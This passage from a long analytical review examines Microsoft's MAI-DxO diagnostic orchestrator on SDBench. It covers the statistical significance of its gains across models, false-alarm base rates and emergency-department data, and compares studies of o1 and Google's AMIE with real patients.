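These are the 2025 results for o3 on all 304 cases. The case counts follow from the percentages.

| Version | Accuracy | Cases solved | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with the baseline prompt | 78.6% | 239 | $7,850 |
| DxO, one panel with a budget | 79.9% | 243 | $2,397 |
| DxO, one panel without a spending limit | 81.9% | 249 | $4,735 |
| DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | 260 | $7,184 |

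A single DxO panel without a spending limit scored 62 percentage points higher than the doctors, but o3 alone scored 59 points higher. DxO therefore accounted for about a twentieth of the lead, or about a tenth in the ensemble setting.

The single panel's gain of ten cases was also small enough to be luck. Nori and colleagues checked this with a paired permutation test, which looks at the cases where the two versions got different results. If DxO made no difference, each of those cases would be equally likely to favor either version. The test randomly picks which version each case favors, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often DxO comes out at least as far ahead as it really did. The accuracy gain on o3 was not statistically significant, but the 40% cut in costs was.

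The preprint omits how many cases each version solved that the other missed, but the test result allows a rough estimate. The table shows how likely a ten-case lead would be by chance alone, for different numbers of cases that only one version solved.

| Solved only by o3 alone | Solved only with DxO | Chance of a lead at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 11 | 21 | 5.5% |
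| 20 | 30 | 10.1% |

If the team used the usual 5% significance threshold, o3 alone must have solved at least 11 cases that DxO got wrong, the reverse of what happened in the hand-sanitizer case. That is at least one case lost for every two DxO gained. Some of these losses would happen even without the orchestrator, since two runs of o3 with the same prompt would probably differ on a few cases.

None of this shows that DxO adds nothing to o3's accuracy. A real gain of three points is hard to detect with 304 cases.

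### What the ensemble gains from extra attempts

The ensemble solved 21 more cases than o3 alone, a statistically significant difference. The single panel accounts for 10 of these, and the other 11 came from running several panels and having another panel choose among their answers.

That second gain may have little to do with the simulated doctors. Running a model several times and picking the best answer often helps whatever the prompt, and o3 alone had only one attempt at each case. A fairer test would run the baseline prompt as many times as the ensemble runs its panels, then use one more call to choose the diagnosis. If o3 also gained 11 cases this way, it would reach 250, or 82.2%, and the ensemble would lead it by ten cases, the same margin the single panel has over one run of o3.

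Microsoft has a good answer on cost, because the whole ensemble's tests and visits cost less than those from a single o3 attempt with the baseline prompt. Repeated attempts by o3 would presumably cost even more. The extra computing is cheap, so it matters only for judging whether the improvement comes from the panel or from the extra attempts.

### Larger gains for weaker models

Across the models in the 2025 study, DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. The gains were statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. Since the team had developed DxO mainly on GPT-4.1, the gains on other models are good evidence that the method isn't tied to one model or company.

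The average is less useful for predicting how much DxO would help a leading model, because the weaker models gained the most. Сизов reported the same pattern in 2026. The last column below shows how many of the model's mistakes DxO eliminated, minus any new ones it introduced.

| Underlying model, CPC cases | Baseline prompt | With DxO | Gain in points | Net share of mistakes eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
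| o3, 2025 | 78.6% | 81.9% | 3.3 | 15% |
| GPT-5, 2026 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 72% | Almost 87% | About 15 | About half |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2026 | 46.4% | Almost 69% | About 22 | About 40% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash with DxO scored lower than GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 without it. A hospital using Gemini 2.5 Flash that could make only one change would have done better to switch to either GPT model than to add the orchestrator. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French article with the same figures, also concluded that much of the performance comes from the models and not only from Microsoft's orchestration.

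Nori and colleagues suggest that the panel gives weaker models a structure they lack. It makes them keep a differential diagnosis and choose tests systematically, so they are less likely to settle on an answer too early or overlook a rare disease. Reasoning models such as o3, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, may already do much of this unprompted. That would explain why o3 and GPT-5 gained so little, but GPT-5.5, a stronger model than either, gained about 15 points.

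### Why GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about four points higher than GPT-5 with DxO but about seven points lower with the baseline prompt. A newer model from the same company should not be worse at diagnosis, so the baseline result needs an explanation.

The difference could be due to chance, but that is unlikely. If the two models had attempted separate sets of 304 cases, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points. They attempted the same cases, which usually makes the margin smaller.

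GPT-5.5's problem seems to be specific to how it handles the CPC cases with only the baseline prompt. With the same prompt, it scored about 85% on the emergency department records that Microsoft added in 2026.

One plausible explanation is that GPT-5.5 stopped investigating too soon. The costs hint at this. According to Сизов, GPT-5 alone cost about $8,400 per case and DxO cut that by about $3,000, but DxO cut GPT-5.5's costs only slightly. Сизов describes these amounts as the cost of running the AI, but in SDBench they are the estimated price of tests and visits. If DxO spends roughly the same with either model, then GPT-5.5 alone must have spent far less than GPT-5 alone, as one would expect if it ordered fewer tests before giving a diagnosis. The average number of tests each model ordered would help to settle this. GPT-5.5 may also have sometimes failed to follow the prompt's formatting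 rules, or given diagnoses that were too vague for the Judge.

Whatever the cause, the baseline prompt evidently does not measure what a model can do, because the ranking of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 reverses when they are run with DxO. If a better plain prompt had put GPT-5.5 four points ahead of GPT-5, the same lead it has with DxO, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 83% alone, and DxO would have added about four points instead of 15. Most of DxO's apparent contribution would then have been due to a baseline prompt that didn't suit the model.

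Nori and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025 that fits this result quite well. They suggested that a model with a simple prompt falls back on default behaviors from its general-use training, and that DxO may override them. Answering promptly, for example, is helpful in most conversations but harmful in a long diagnostic investigation. If this is right, DxO does help GPT-5.5, but a few sentences of instructions might help it just as much.

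GPT-5.5 is recent enough to have trained on every CPC case in the benchmark, so its high score with DxO could be partly due to memorisation. But a model that had memorised the answers should have been able to give many of them with the baseline prompt too, and GPT-5.5 scored only 72% with that prompt. Memorisation could still have contributed a few points.

### A stronger version of the baseline

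The baseline prompt describes the model as a diagnostic assistant and explains how to mark up questions, test orders and the final answer. Its only diagnostic guidance is to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis". It doesn't mention prices or include instructions to keep a list of possible diseases or reconsider before answering. DxO's instructions cover all three, and the developers could refine them on 248 cases.

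Nori and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt minimal, to see what each model could do out of the box and to treat every company's models alike. This is a reasonable way to compare models, although GPT-5.5's result casts some doubt on it. It is a much weaker way to measure the value of a panel, because the versions with and without the panel differ in nearly everything, including how much advice they contain.

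The cost comparison has the same problem. The baseline prompt didn't tell o3 to save money and, if anything, encouraged spending by advising it to order enough tests. It also let o3 order any number of tests at once, while DxO can order at most three. Restricting DxO to one request at a time cut its costs by about a fifth on the held-out cases without lowering its accuracy, so some of its savings over o3 may come from the three-test limit, which could be added to the baseline prompt in one sentence.

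Intermediate versions would show where the gain comes from:

- The baseline prompt, plus a limit of three tests per turn and an instruction to prefer cheaper ones.
- The same prompt, plus DxO's advice on reasoning, written for a single doctor: rank the three likeliest conditions, look for evidence against the favorite, and review the answer before giving it.
- The same advice again, but with the model writing about as much text per turn as DxO's panel does, in case the benefit comes simply from thinking for longer.
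- DxO itself.

If the second version matched DxO, the simulated panel would be unnecessary, although its advice would still be valuable. This result would matter most to a buyer, since a page of instructions is much easier to maintain than an orchestrator. If DxO remained clearly ahead of the third version, some of its advantage would probably come from the panel format.

Outside researchers with a license for the cases can test everything on this list except DxO. They could compare their results with DxO's published scores, as long as they used the same underlying model and Judge.

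### Taking the panel apart

The preprint reports no test that removes a single role, such as Dr. Challenger, and leaves the others in place. Such a test, called an ablation, is the usual way to find out which parts of an AI system contribute to its performance.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to testing each role separately. At 15 cents per case, running the underlying model once on all 304 cases costs about $46. Removing each of the five roles in turn and repeating each version 20 times would take 100 passes, or about $4,600, plus the cost of running the Gatekeeper and Judge. The repetition is necessary because a language model's answers vary between runs, and a single pass could easily hide the effect of removing one role.

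The choice of model would also matter. DxO improves o3 by only about three points, which leaves little for any one role to contribute. Gemini 2.5 Flash gains about 22 points, so removing an important role should produce a visible drop. But a weak model may need different help from a strong one. For example, Dr. Hypothesis could be essential for Gemini 2.5 Flash and redundant for GPT-5.

*The optimization paradox in clinical AI multi-agent systems* (Bedi et al., 2025) gives a good reason not to judge a part of such a system by how well it performs on its own. The study used the records of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions, and divided diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and drawing up a differential. Systems with a separate agent for each step generally did better than one model doing everything. But a system assembled from the best performer at each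 step diagnosed only 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for a top multi-agent system. The likely reason is that the agents in the assembled system did not work well with one another's output.

The study gives some support to dividing up diagnostic work. It is only indirect evidence about DxO, whose five roles share a model and a conversation, which makes it easier to pass information between them. It raises more doubt about King and Nori's prediction that orchestrating multiple language models will be critical in complex clinical work, because choosing the best model for each job and connecting them may produce a worse system than using one good model throughout.

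### What a hospital would be paying for

DxO's advantage nearly disappeared on the emergency department cases. Sizov reported that DxO made little difference to accuracy or cost with GPT-5. With GPT-5.5, scores were about 85% with or without DxO, at similar cost.

Microsoft's researchers replied that accuracy gains shrink as models approach the maximum possible score. This is partly right, since a model that already solves 79% of the cases can gain at most 21 percentage points. But the emergency results don't fit this explanation well. 박 gives DxO's score on those cases as 80%. If DxO was running on GPT-5, as it appears to have been for the main CPC result, then GPT-5 alone also scored about 80%. In that case, DxO didn't improve on GPT-5, even though GPT-5.5's results showed that a score at least five points higher was possible.

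A Microsoft spokesperson added that DxO helps optimize accuracy and cost together. This reply is stronger, at least for the CPC cases. In 2026, DxO's cheapest reported setting scored 79.6% at $1,303 per case, while GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% at about $8,400, so DxO achieved about the same accuracy for less than a sixth of the price. It is still unclear how much of that saving the model would achieve with a plain prompt to keep costs down. The reply is less convincing for the emergency cases, where Sizov reported hardly any improvement in cost either.

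Nori and colleagues also argue that an orchestrator that works with any model spares hospitals from having to "version chase" each new release. The 2026 results support this. At a hospital using the baseline prompt, upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would have lowered accuracy on hard cases by about seven points, even though the new model was better. With DxO, the same upgrade would have raised accuracy by about four points. Protection against such drops could matter more than the average gain, particularly for a hospital without staff who can rewrite and retest prompts.

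A hospital using DxO would still have reason to upgrade the underlying model. DxO scored 81.9% with o3, 83.2% with GPT-5 and almost 87% with GPT-5.5, so a hospital that stayed on o3 would have scored about five percentage points lower than one that moved to GPT-5.5.

If models keep improving, they will probably need less help forming and questioning hypotheses. They will still need instructions on how a particular hospital weighs a missed diagnosis against the price of another scan, because the hospital makes that choice and a model cannot learn it from medical texts. DxO's budget controls are one way to express the choice, and may remain useful after the simulated panel is no longer needed. Before buying DxO for its emergency department, a hospital should use its past records to test the newest available model with a carefully written plain prompt, since even the minimal prompt did as well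 as DxO on the emergency cases in Microsoft's study.

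## Checking the result on emergency admissions and common illness

All the patients in the CPC cases were seriously ill, so a system that suspected serious disease in everyone would not be penalized for it. In a clinic, the same system would send many healthy people for unnecessary tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they "could not measure false positive rates", because nobody in the benchmark was healthy or had a harmless complaint. They also did not know whether DxO's advantage would carry over to everyday illness. The emergency department cases that Microsoft added in 2026 partly address these limitations.

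### Why false alarms matter more when a disease is rare

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients at a clinic has a certain disease, and that an AI system flags 85% of the patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients, it would flag about 50 of the 999 without the disease and, 85% of the time, the one who has it. On average, fewer than one of the roughly 51 flagged patients would have the disease.

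In general, if a share *p* of patients has the disease, the system detects a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then the share of flagged patients who are really ill is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here that is 0.00085 / (0.00085 + 0.04995), or 1.7%. The same system looks very different when the disease is more common:

| Patients with the disease | Correct flags per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of flagged patients who are ill |
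|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.85 | 50 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.5 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 in 5 | 170 | 40 | 81% |
| All of them | 850 | 0 | 100% |

The CPC cases are like the last row. They include no healthy patients, so a system with a false-alarm rate of 50% would get the same score as one with a rate of 5%.

Unlike the system in this example, DxO investigates before it commits to a diagnosis, so a second test can correct a false alarm. If all 51 flagged patients had another test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, only about three would still be flagged. Each would have a 22% chance of being ill, up from 1.7%. But about 50 people without the disease would have had the second test, which matters a great deal if that test is a biopsy.

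Language models can also underrate urgency. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, did so in up to 52% of emergencies. A system can easily reduce its false alarms by missing more disease, so a useful test has to measure both.

### 325 admissions from a Boston hospital

For the *Science* study, Microsoft's researchers took 325 admissions from MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency department part of the MIMIC database. The database holds de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Chouayfati and colleagues say the records date from 2008 to 2019. EconoTimes called the cases "more typical" than the journal cases and said they formed the second part of the same step-by-step benchmark.

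DxO diagnosed 80.3% of these cases correctly (261 of 325), and the doctors 46.8%. The margin of error for DxO is about four points either way, so chance can't explain its 33-point lead. The lead is smaller than on the CPC cases, where DxO was 47 points ahead of the open-book doctors and 61 ahead of the closed-book ones. EconoTimes and 박 each give a single figure for the doctors on the emergency cases and don't specify whether those doctors could look things up. Almost all of the lead comes from the underlying model rather than from DxO, as Begeek also reported.

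The doctors did better on these cases than on the journal's, as one would expect with more common diseases, but DxO did slightly worse, which is a little surprising. One possible reason for DxO's result is that the reference diagnoses are less reliable. The journal publishes a CPC case only with a confirmed diagnosis, but an ordinary hospital record contains whatever the treating doctors concluded, and sometimes nobody confirmed it.

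Many hospital patients also have several conditions at once. Suppose a patient arrives breathless with both pneumonia and heart failure, and the hospital lists pneumonia first. A test-taker who answers "heart failure" has found a real problem, but a Judge that compares answers with the first-listed diagnosis would mark it wrong. Chouayfati and colleagues kept the secondary diagnoses in their version of the MIMIC records so that they could spot such answers. If the records are ambiguous in, say, one case in ten, even a perfect diagnostician would score well below 100%. This would lower the doctors' score as well as DxO's, so it isn't a reason to doubt DxO's lead.

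Turning a hospital record into a test also takes care, because the notes often name the disease. For part of their data, Chouayfati and colleagues used a collection of abdominal cases whose compilers had removed the conclusions from scan reports and dropped any patient whose history mentioned the diagnosis. How Microsoft's team chose its 325 cases also matters, because MIMIC contains many thousands of admissions, whereas the CPC cases were consecutive and left no room for choice. A rule that kept only records with one clear diagnosis would make the set easier to grade but less like the cases a hospital normally sees.

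### The patients who went home

The new cases fix two weaknesses of the CPC set. They come from the records of ordinary patients rather than from cases an editor chose as instructive, and they include more common conditions. This makes it much harder to argue that DxO is good only at recognizing the kinds of disease that get into journals.

The emergency cases are a much weaker test for false alarms, because the hospital had admitted every patient after an emergency doctor examined them and decided they were too ill to go home. In an emergency department, the doctor doesn't yet know whether a patient needs a bed, so Microsoft's set differs from the situation Blanco (2026) compares it to in *MAI-DxO de Microsoft*, which is facing an ambiguous case there at three in the morning.

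The same database gives some idea of how many people this leaves out. Chouayfati and colleagues started with 425,087 emergency visits and narrowed them down to 68,346 patients, one visit each. Of these, 18,906 were admitted and 49,440 (72%) went home from the emergency department. Microsoft's set does not cover the patients who went home. Their share of the whole department is probably lower than 72%, because the researchers excluded people who arrived by ambulance, were in extreme pain or needed immediate life-saving treatment. The group would still be very large, and it includes people with indigestion, muscle strain or anxiety whose symptoms can resemble those of a heart attack.

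The simulated emergency cases are also still just a few lines of text. A doctor in the department can see whether a patient is gray and sweating or chatting happily and eating a sandwich, and this often settles how worried to be. Not being able to see the patient may matter more for recognizing that there is no disease than for naming one.

### OpenAI's o1 in an emergency department

Two other studies from April 2026 tested language models without DxO. The larger, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* on April 30. Most of its authors work at Harvard, Beth Israel and other university hospitals, but the study isn't completely independent of Microsoft, because Eric Horvitz co-wrote both it and the DxO preprint.

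The researchers ran six experiments, mostly with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. Five used written cases, including 143 CPC cases in which the model saw the whole presentation at once. It listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of them and put it first in 52%. The sixth used the actual records of 76 patients from Beth Israel's emergency department. o1 and two senior doctors each wrote a differential diagnosis at three points in each patient's stay, using only the information available by then. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

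| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, when a nurse assesses urgency | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The scores are the share of patients for whom the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close. On arrival, o1's list met that standard for nine more patients than the better doctor's. By admission, its lead over that doctor was two patients, which could easily be luck. So o1 was most useful when the least information was available, although it was also least accurate then.

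These patients came from the same hospital as Microsoft's emergency cases, which allows a rough comparison. At admission, o1 scored 82%, about the same as DxO's 80% in Microsoft's test. The doctors in Brodeur's study scored 70% and 79%, compared with 47% for the doctors in Microsoft's. Brodeur's doctors could list several diagnoses and read the record instead of having to request information through a chat window, and they may also have been better doctors. But the comparison suggests that a fair part of DxO's 33-point lead depends on the format of Microsoft's test. If so, DxO's advantage over a doctor who can read the patient's notes could be much smaller.

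The study by Brodeur and colleagues can't settle the question of false alarms either. Every patient had a diagnosis at the point of admission, so the group evidently included nobody who went straight home. The grading also didn't penalize suspecting diseases the patient didn't have. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science*, the physician allenlimd argued that a list of diagnoses earned full credit if the right one appeared anywhere in it, however long the list was. In another experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn disease, a bowel disorder. Graders still rated the plan "helpful".

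The letter also cites an experiment in which researchers asked language models to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases. They compared the models' estimates with those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to allenlimd, every group, including the models, overestimated the probability of uncommon conditions. Brodeur and colleagues found that the models' estimates varied less than the clinicians' did, and that o1-preview did much better than the clinicians on one case of possible heart disease. Five cases are too few to generalize from, but a system that starts with too high a probability for a rare disease will order tests that a correct calculation would not justify, and the CPC cases would not reveal the mistake.

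M3 Global Research describes a recent transplant patient from the study who came in with breathing symptoms and turned out to have a flesh-destroying infection that needed surgery. The model suspected the infection considerably earlier than the treating doctor did, which could have been extremely valuable for that patient. To know whether a hospital should want such warnings, we would also need to know how many other patients the model would suspect of having the same infection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the related criticism that the paper doesn't analyze where the model fails, or for whom.

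The researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next, and that the exact diagnosis is often not the main concern. An earlier version of the paper, released in December 2024, was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the title in *Science* omits the word "superhuman".

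### Good final answers and poor lists

The other study, published in *JAMA Network Open* on April 13, 2026, seems at first to contradict this one. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 written cases, revealing each case in stages. HealthDay (2026) reported that every model failed more than 80% of the time at drawing up a differential diagnosis, but less than 40% of the time at naming the final diagnosis. Rao said that the models are good at naming a diagnosis "once the data is complete" but struggle at the start of a case.

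A failure rate above 80% sounds as if the models hardly ever thought of the right disease. The study's overall score shows that this can't be what it means. That score combines accuracy on five skills, including differential diagnosis, by plotting each on its own axis of a five-sided chart and measuring the area inside. The area consists of five triangles, and the size of each depends on the product of two neighboring scores. Suppose that a model had only 20% accuracy on differential diagnosis and was perfect at everything else. Three triangles would be full size and two would be a fifth of full size, so the overall score would be

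(3 + 2 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.68.

The best model, xAI's Grok 4, scored 0.78, which required at least 45% accuracy on differential diagnosis even if it was perfect on the other four skills. The 80% failure rate must therefore come from a stricter standard. Presumably it counts a list of diagnoses as a failure unless the whole list is right, while the accuracy figure gives partial credit.

The two studies mostly agree, although they scored lists of diagnoses differently. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit for a list that contained the right answer, as a long list often does. Rao and colleagues seem to have marked down lists that missed a diagnosis or included an extra one. A model that lists many plausible diseases, including the right one, would do well in the first study and badly in the second. Both studies found that models do better with more information. When patients first arrived, o1 did better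 than two doctors, but it was still wrong about a third of the patients, while the doctors were wrong about nearly half.

The stricter standard is more relevant to false alarms, because each wrong disease on a list can lead to a test. SDBench avoids part of this problem by requiring a single final diagnosis. But DxO chooses its tests based on a list of three conditions, and some of them could be unnecessary even when its final diagnosis is right.

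According to M3 Global Research's summary, the weakness that Rao and colleagues found is settling on a diagnosis too early, which DxO's Dr. Challenger is supposed to counter. If newer models still often did this, we would expect DxO to help on the emergency cases, but it didn't. Perhaps GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 no longer do this much, or perhaps it seldom causes errors in the emergency cases because the first plausible diagnosis is usually right.

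The models in both studies are now old. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged that newer models such as o3 had replaced it. In Rao's study, the lowest score went to Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, and the highest to Grok 4, from July 2025. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as both papers. If an old model could beat two doctors in an emergency department, a newer one probably can too. But the finding that models draw up poor lists could be out of date, and someone would have to repeat the test to find out. Neither study measured false alarms in healthy people, so finding out how often newer models raise them would take a new experiment.

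### A data set for false alarms

The right data set would include everyone who sought care during a given period, whether or not they turned out to be ill. It would record what happened to them over the following weeks, because a doctor who sends a patient home can be wrong. The test-taker would need the option to answer "nothing serious, no further tests", and the scoring would count missed diseases, false alarms and unnecessary tests separately.

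The sample would also have to be large. In the example of the disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000, the false-alarm rate must be below about 0.085% for at least half of the flagged patients to be ill. Even a system that raised no false alarms would have to be tested on about 3,500 people without the disease to show with 95% confidence that its rate was that low. At the 2025 price of 15 cents per case, running DxO on all of them would cost roughly $530, plus the cost of the Gatekeeper and Judge. Recruited doctors would need nearly 700 hours to work through the same cases at the pace of the 2025 study, but the records already show what the treating doctors decided, which could serve as the comparison.

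No published data set meets all these requirements. The closest is MTDiag, released in August 2026 by Chouayfati and colleagues, which includes 49,440 patients who went home. It also improves on SDBench, whose patients are unusually articulate, because its patients' answers come from a language model trained to write like an ordinary chatbot user, who is often vague. *EarlyDx* (2026), another emergency benchmark, is "admission-anchored" according to its subtitle, so it probably has the same gap as Microsoft's set.

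MTDiag's weakness is its sparse records for these patients, which contain only the main complaint, vital signs such as pulse and temperature, a questionnaire and the emergency doctor's diagnosis. Only the admitted patients have detailed histories and scan reports. This may well be why Microsoft used admissions, since a Gatekeeper without a full record would have to invent nearly everything.

For healthy patients, inventing results could defeat the purpose of the test. A Gatekeeper that returns the most likely result would report every test on a healthy person as normal, and DxO would have nothing to be misled by. Real tests aren't like that. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood test so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it. A healthy person who has seven unrelated tests, about the number that doctors ordered per case in the 2025 study, therefore has a 30% chance of at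 least one abnormal result:

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30.

An abnormal result can lead to a scan, the scan can find a harmless lump, and the lump can lead to a biopsy. It would therefore be even more important here than on the CPC cases for the Gatekeeper to return misleading results as often as real tests do.

Some of the follow-up information may already exist. Chouayfati and colleagues kept only one visit per patient so that frequent visitors wouldn't dominate the data. The discarded visits could show which patients returned within a few weeks and were admitted. They would miss patients who went to another hospital or died at home, so they would provide only an approximate check on whether the first doctor was right to send a patient home.

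Unnecessary testing is easier to study than false diagnoses, because researchers can count what a system orders for patients whose doctors ordered nothing, as the Stanford study of ordinary visits did. Running DxO on the same visits at its cheapest setting, with GPT-5.5 alone for comparison, would quickly show whether Dr. Stewardship can keep DxO from ordering tests for patients who need none.

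## Testing with real patients

A hospital considering DxO would want to know whether its patients would do better with it. The journal cases and emergency records can't show this, because DxO's advice didn't affect any patient's care. Researchers usually study this in stages, so that a serious fault in the system harms as few people as possible.

### From simulation to a randomized trial

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
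|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI works through written cases | Whether it can find the diagnosis when given good information | How it copes with real patients |
| Silent parallel use | Real patients talk to the AI, but their doctors don't see its advice | How often the AI and the doctors are right about the same patients | What doctors would do with the advice |
| Supervised use | Patients or doctors see the advice while a clinician watches for danger | Common hazards, and whether people find the system usable | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
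| Randomized trial | Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the AI | Whether the AI changes patients' health on average | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

Running a system on stored records, as in the o1 study, falls between simulation and parallel use.

The gap between parallel use and a randomized trial is larger than it looks, because the trial also tests how doctors react. Suppose that in a group of patients, only the AI would diagnose *a* of them correctly, and only the doctors would diagnose *b* of them correctly. If doctors accept the AI's correct advice for a share *f* of the first group, and its wrong advice misleads them about a share *g* of the second, the number of correct diagnoses changes by

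*fa* − *gb*.

In a group of 1,000 patients with *a* = 100 and *b* = 40, a parallel study would find that the AI made 60 more correct diagnoses than the doctors. If doctors accept half of the correct advice and the wrong advice misleads them a quarter of the time, they gain 50 diagnoses and lose 10, for a net gain of 40. If they accept only a fifth of the correct advice and the wrong advice misleads them half the time, they gain 20 and lose 20, for no net gain. A parallel study measures *a* and *b* but not *f* and *g*.

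Even a net increase in correct diagnoses may not improve patients' health, because some illnesses clear up regardless of the diagnosis and others have no good treatment.

### Microsoft's study in Boston

Microsoft's next step is a parallel study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital that supplied the emergency records for the *Science* paper. King explained the design to TechCrunch, and Сизов relayed it. Every patient gets the usual care, including triage, specialist advice, tests, treatment and a decision about whether the patient can safely go home. Those who consent also talk to DxO. Microsoft and its partners then compare DxO's recommendations with the doctors'.

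Reports disagree on whether the study has begun. 박 wrote on October 23, 2026 that Microsoft had started clinical research with real patients in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital. A day later, EconoTimes reported that the study was still planned and that Microsoft had given no start date. Both could be right if the partners have started work but have not enrolled any patients.

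King expects it to be the largest study of its kind, but none of these reports gives a number of patients, a main outcome or a registration. Researchers register a study by publicly recording what they will measure before they start, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards. Registration matters more than usual for DxO because it has several settings and runs on many models. A registration that named one setting, one underlying model and one scoring method would keep readers from crediting one setting with another's results, as some readers did with the *Science* study.

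The study could fill the biggest gap in the evidence so far, the lack of patients well enough to go home. If the researchers enroll such patients and check on them weeks later, they can count the false alarms and the diseases that DxO or the doctors missed.

The researchers will have more trouble testing the step-by-step part of DxO's work. If DxO asks for a biopsy that the doctors never order, there is no result to give it, and it must stop or continue without one. In SDBench, the Gatekeeper would make up a result. The reverse case is easier, because if the doctors order a scan that DxO did not ask for, the researchers can withhold the findings and see whether DxO still reaches the right diagnosis. The study can therefore check whether DxO would have reached the right diagnosis with fewer tests than the doctors used, but not whether the extra tests it requested would have helped.

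A parallel study can also affect the patient's care, because the patient hears DxO's questions. If DxO had asked a real patient about drinking hand sanitizer, the patient might well have mentioned it to the next doctor. That would help the patient but hide part of DxO's advantage. The researchers could limit this by having some patients see the doctor first.

Researchers also need a rule for what to do when DxO suspects something deadly that the doctors seem to have missed. Telling the doctors is clearly right, but it ends the comparison for that patient, who may be one of the few for whom the advice matters most.

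According to Сизов, King said the study would provide very convincing evidence on whether such systems can be deployed more widely, but that claim is too strong for this design. If DxO did well, the result would justify letting doctors see its advice under supervision, and then a randomized trial. The result would also apply mainly to patients well enough to consent and hold a conversation, which excludes many of the sickest people in an emergency department.

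### Google's AMIE at the same hospital

Google has already tested AMIE, its conversational system for taking a medical history and suggesting diagnoses, with patients at Beth Israel. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its supervised use with 100 patients at the hospital's primary care practice between April and November 2025. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Its first author, Peter Brodeur, also led the o1 study.

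Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, potentially harmful advice, or a request from the patient. AMIE told patients which diagnoses they might want to discuss at the appointment, and their own clinician received the transcript with a summary.

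The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 chats. This is encouraging, but so few chats can't rule out a fairly common hazard. If supervisors needed to stop 3% of all chats, the probability of seeing no stops in 100 would still be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). The practice had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study period, and 3% of those would be about 44.

Supervisors sometimes stepped in without stopping the chat. In one case, AMIE had told a patient that a past operation was still to come. In another, the supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency. The preprint reports three such chats, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six.

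The patients were also a fairly low-risk group. Each had a single complaint, staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Participants had to speak English and use a computer rather than a phone. Over half of the practice's urgent appointments were for people over 60, but about half of the participants were under 50.

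Eight weeks later, to assess accuracy, three doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments, and settled on a final diagnosis for each.

| Where AMIE listed the final diagnosis | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| In the top three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the top seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

The 90% figure needs some care because it allows seven guesses and because AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. Most of the clinicians who answered a survey had looked at AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient. If AMIE suggested sinusitis and the clinician agreed, sinusitis went into the record, where the reviewers would later find it. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so there was often nothing to correct a mistake that AMIE and the clinician shared. AMIE tended to score higher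 on these cases, perhaps because they were easier or because it had influenced the recorded diagnoses. Microsoft's design should avoid this problem as long as the doctors in Boston don't see DxO's advice.

Brodeur and colleagues also had other doctors compare AMIE's lists and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing which was which. These doctors rated the lists about equally and saw no significant difference in whether the plans were safe or appropriate, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and better value for money. AMIE had only the chat to go on, while the clinicians met the patient and usually had AMIE's summary too, so the study did not compare AMIE with unaided doctors. Still, the clinicians' lead on cost is relevant to Microsoft's claim that DxO saves money. Knowing what a particular clinic can easily do for a particular patient probably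 helps a lot, and SDBench doesn't test it.

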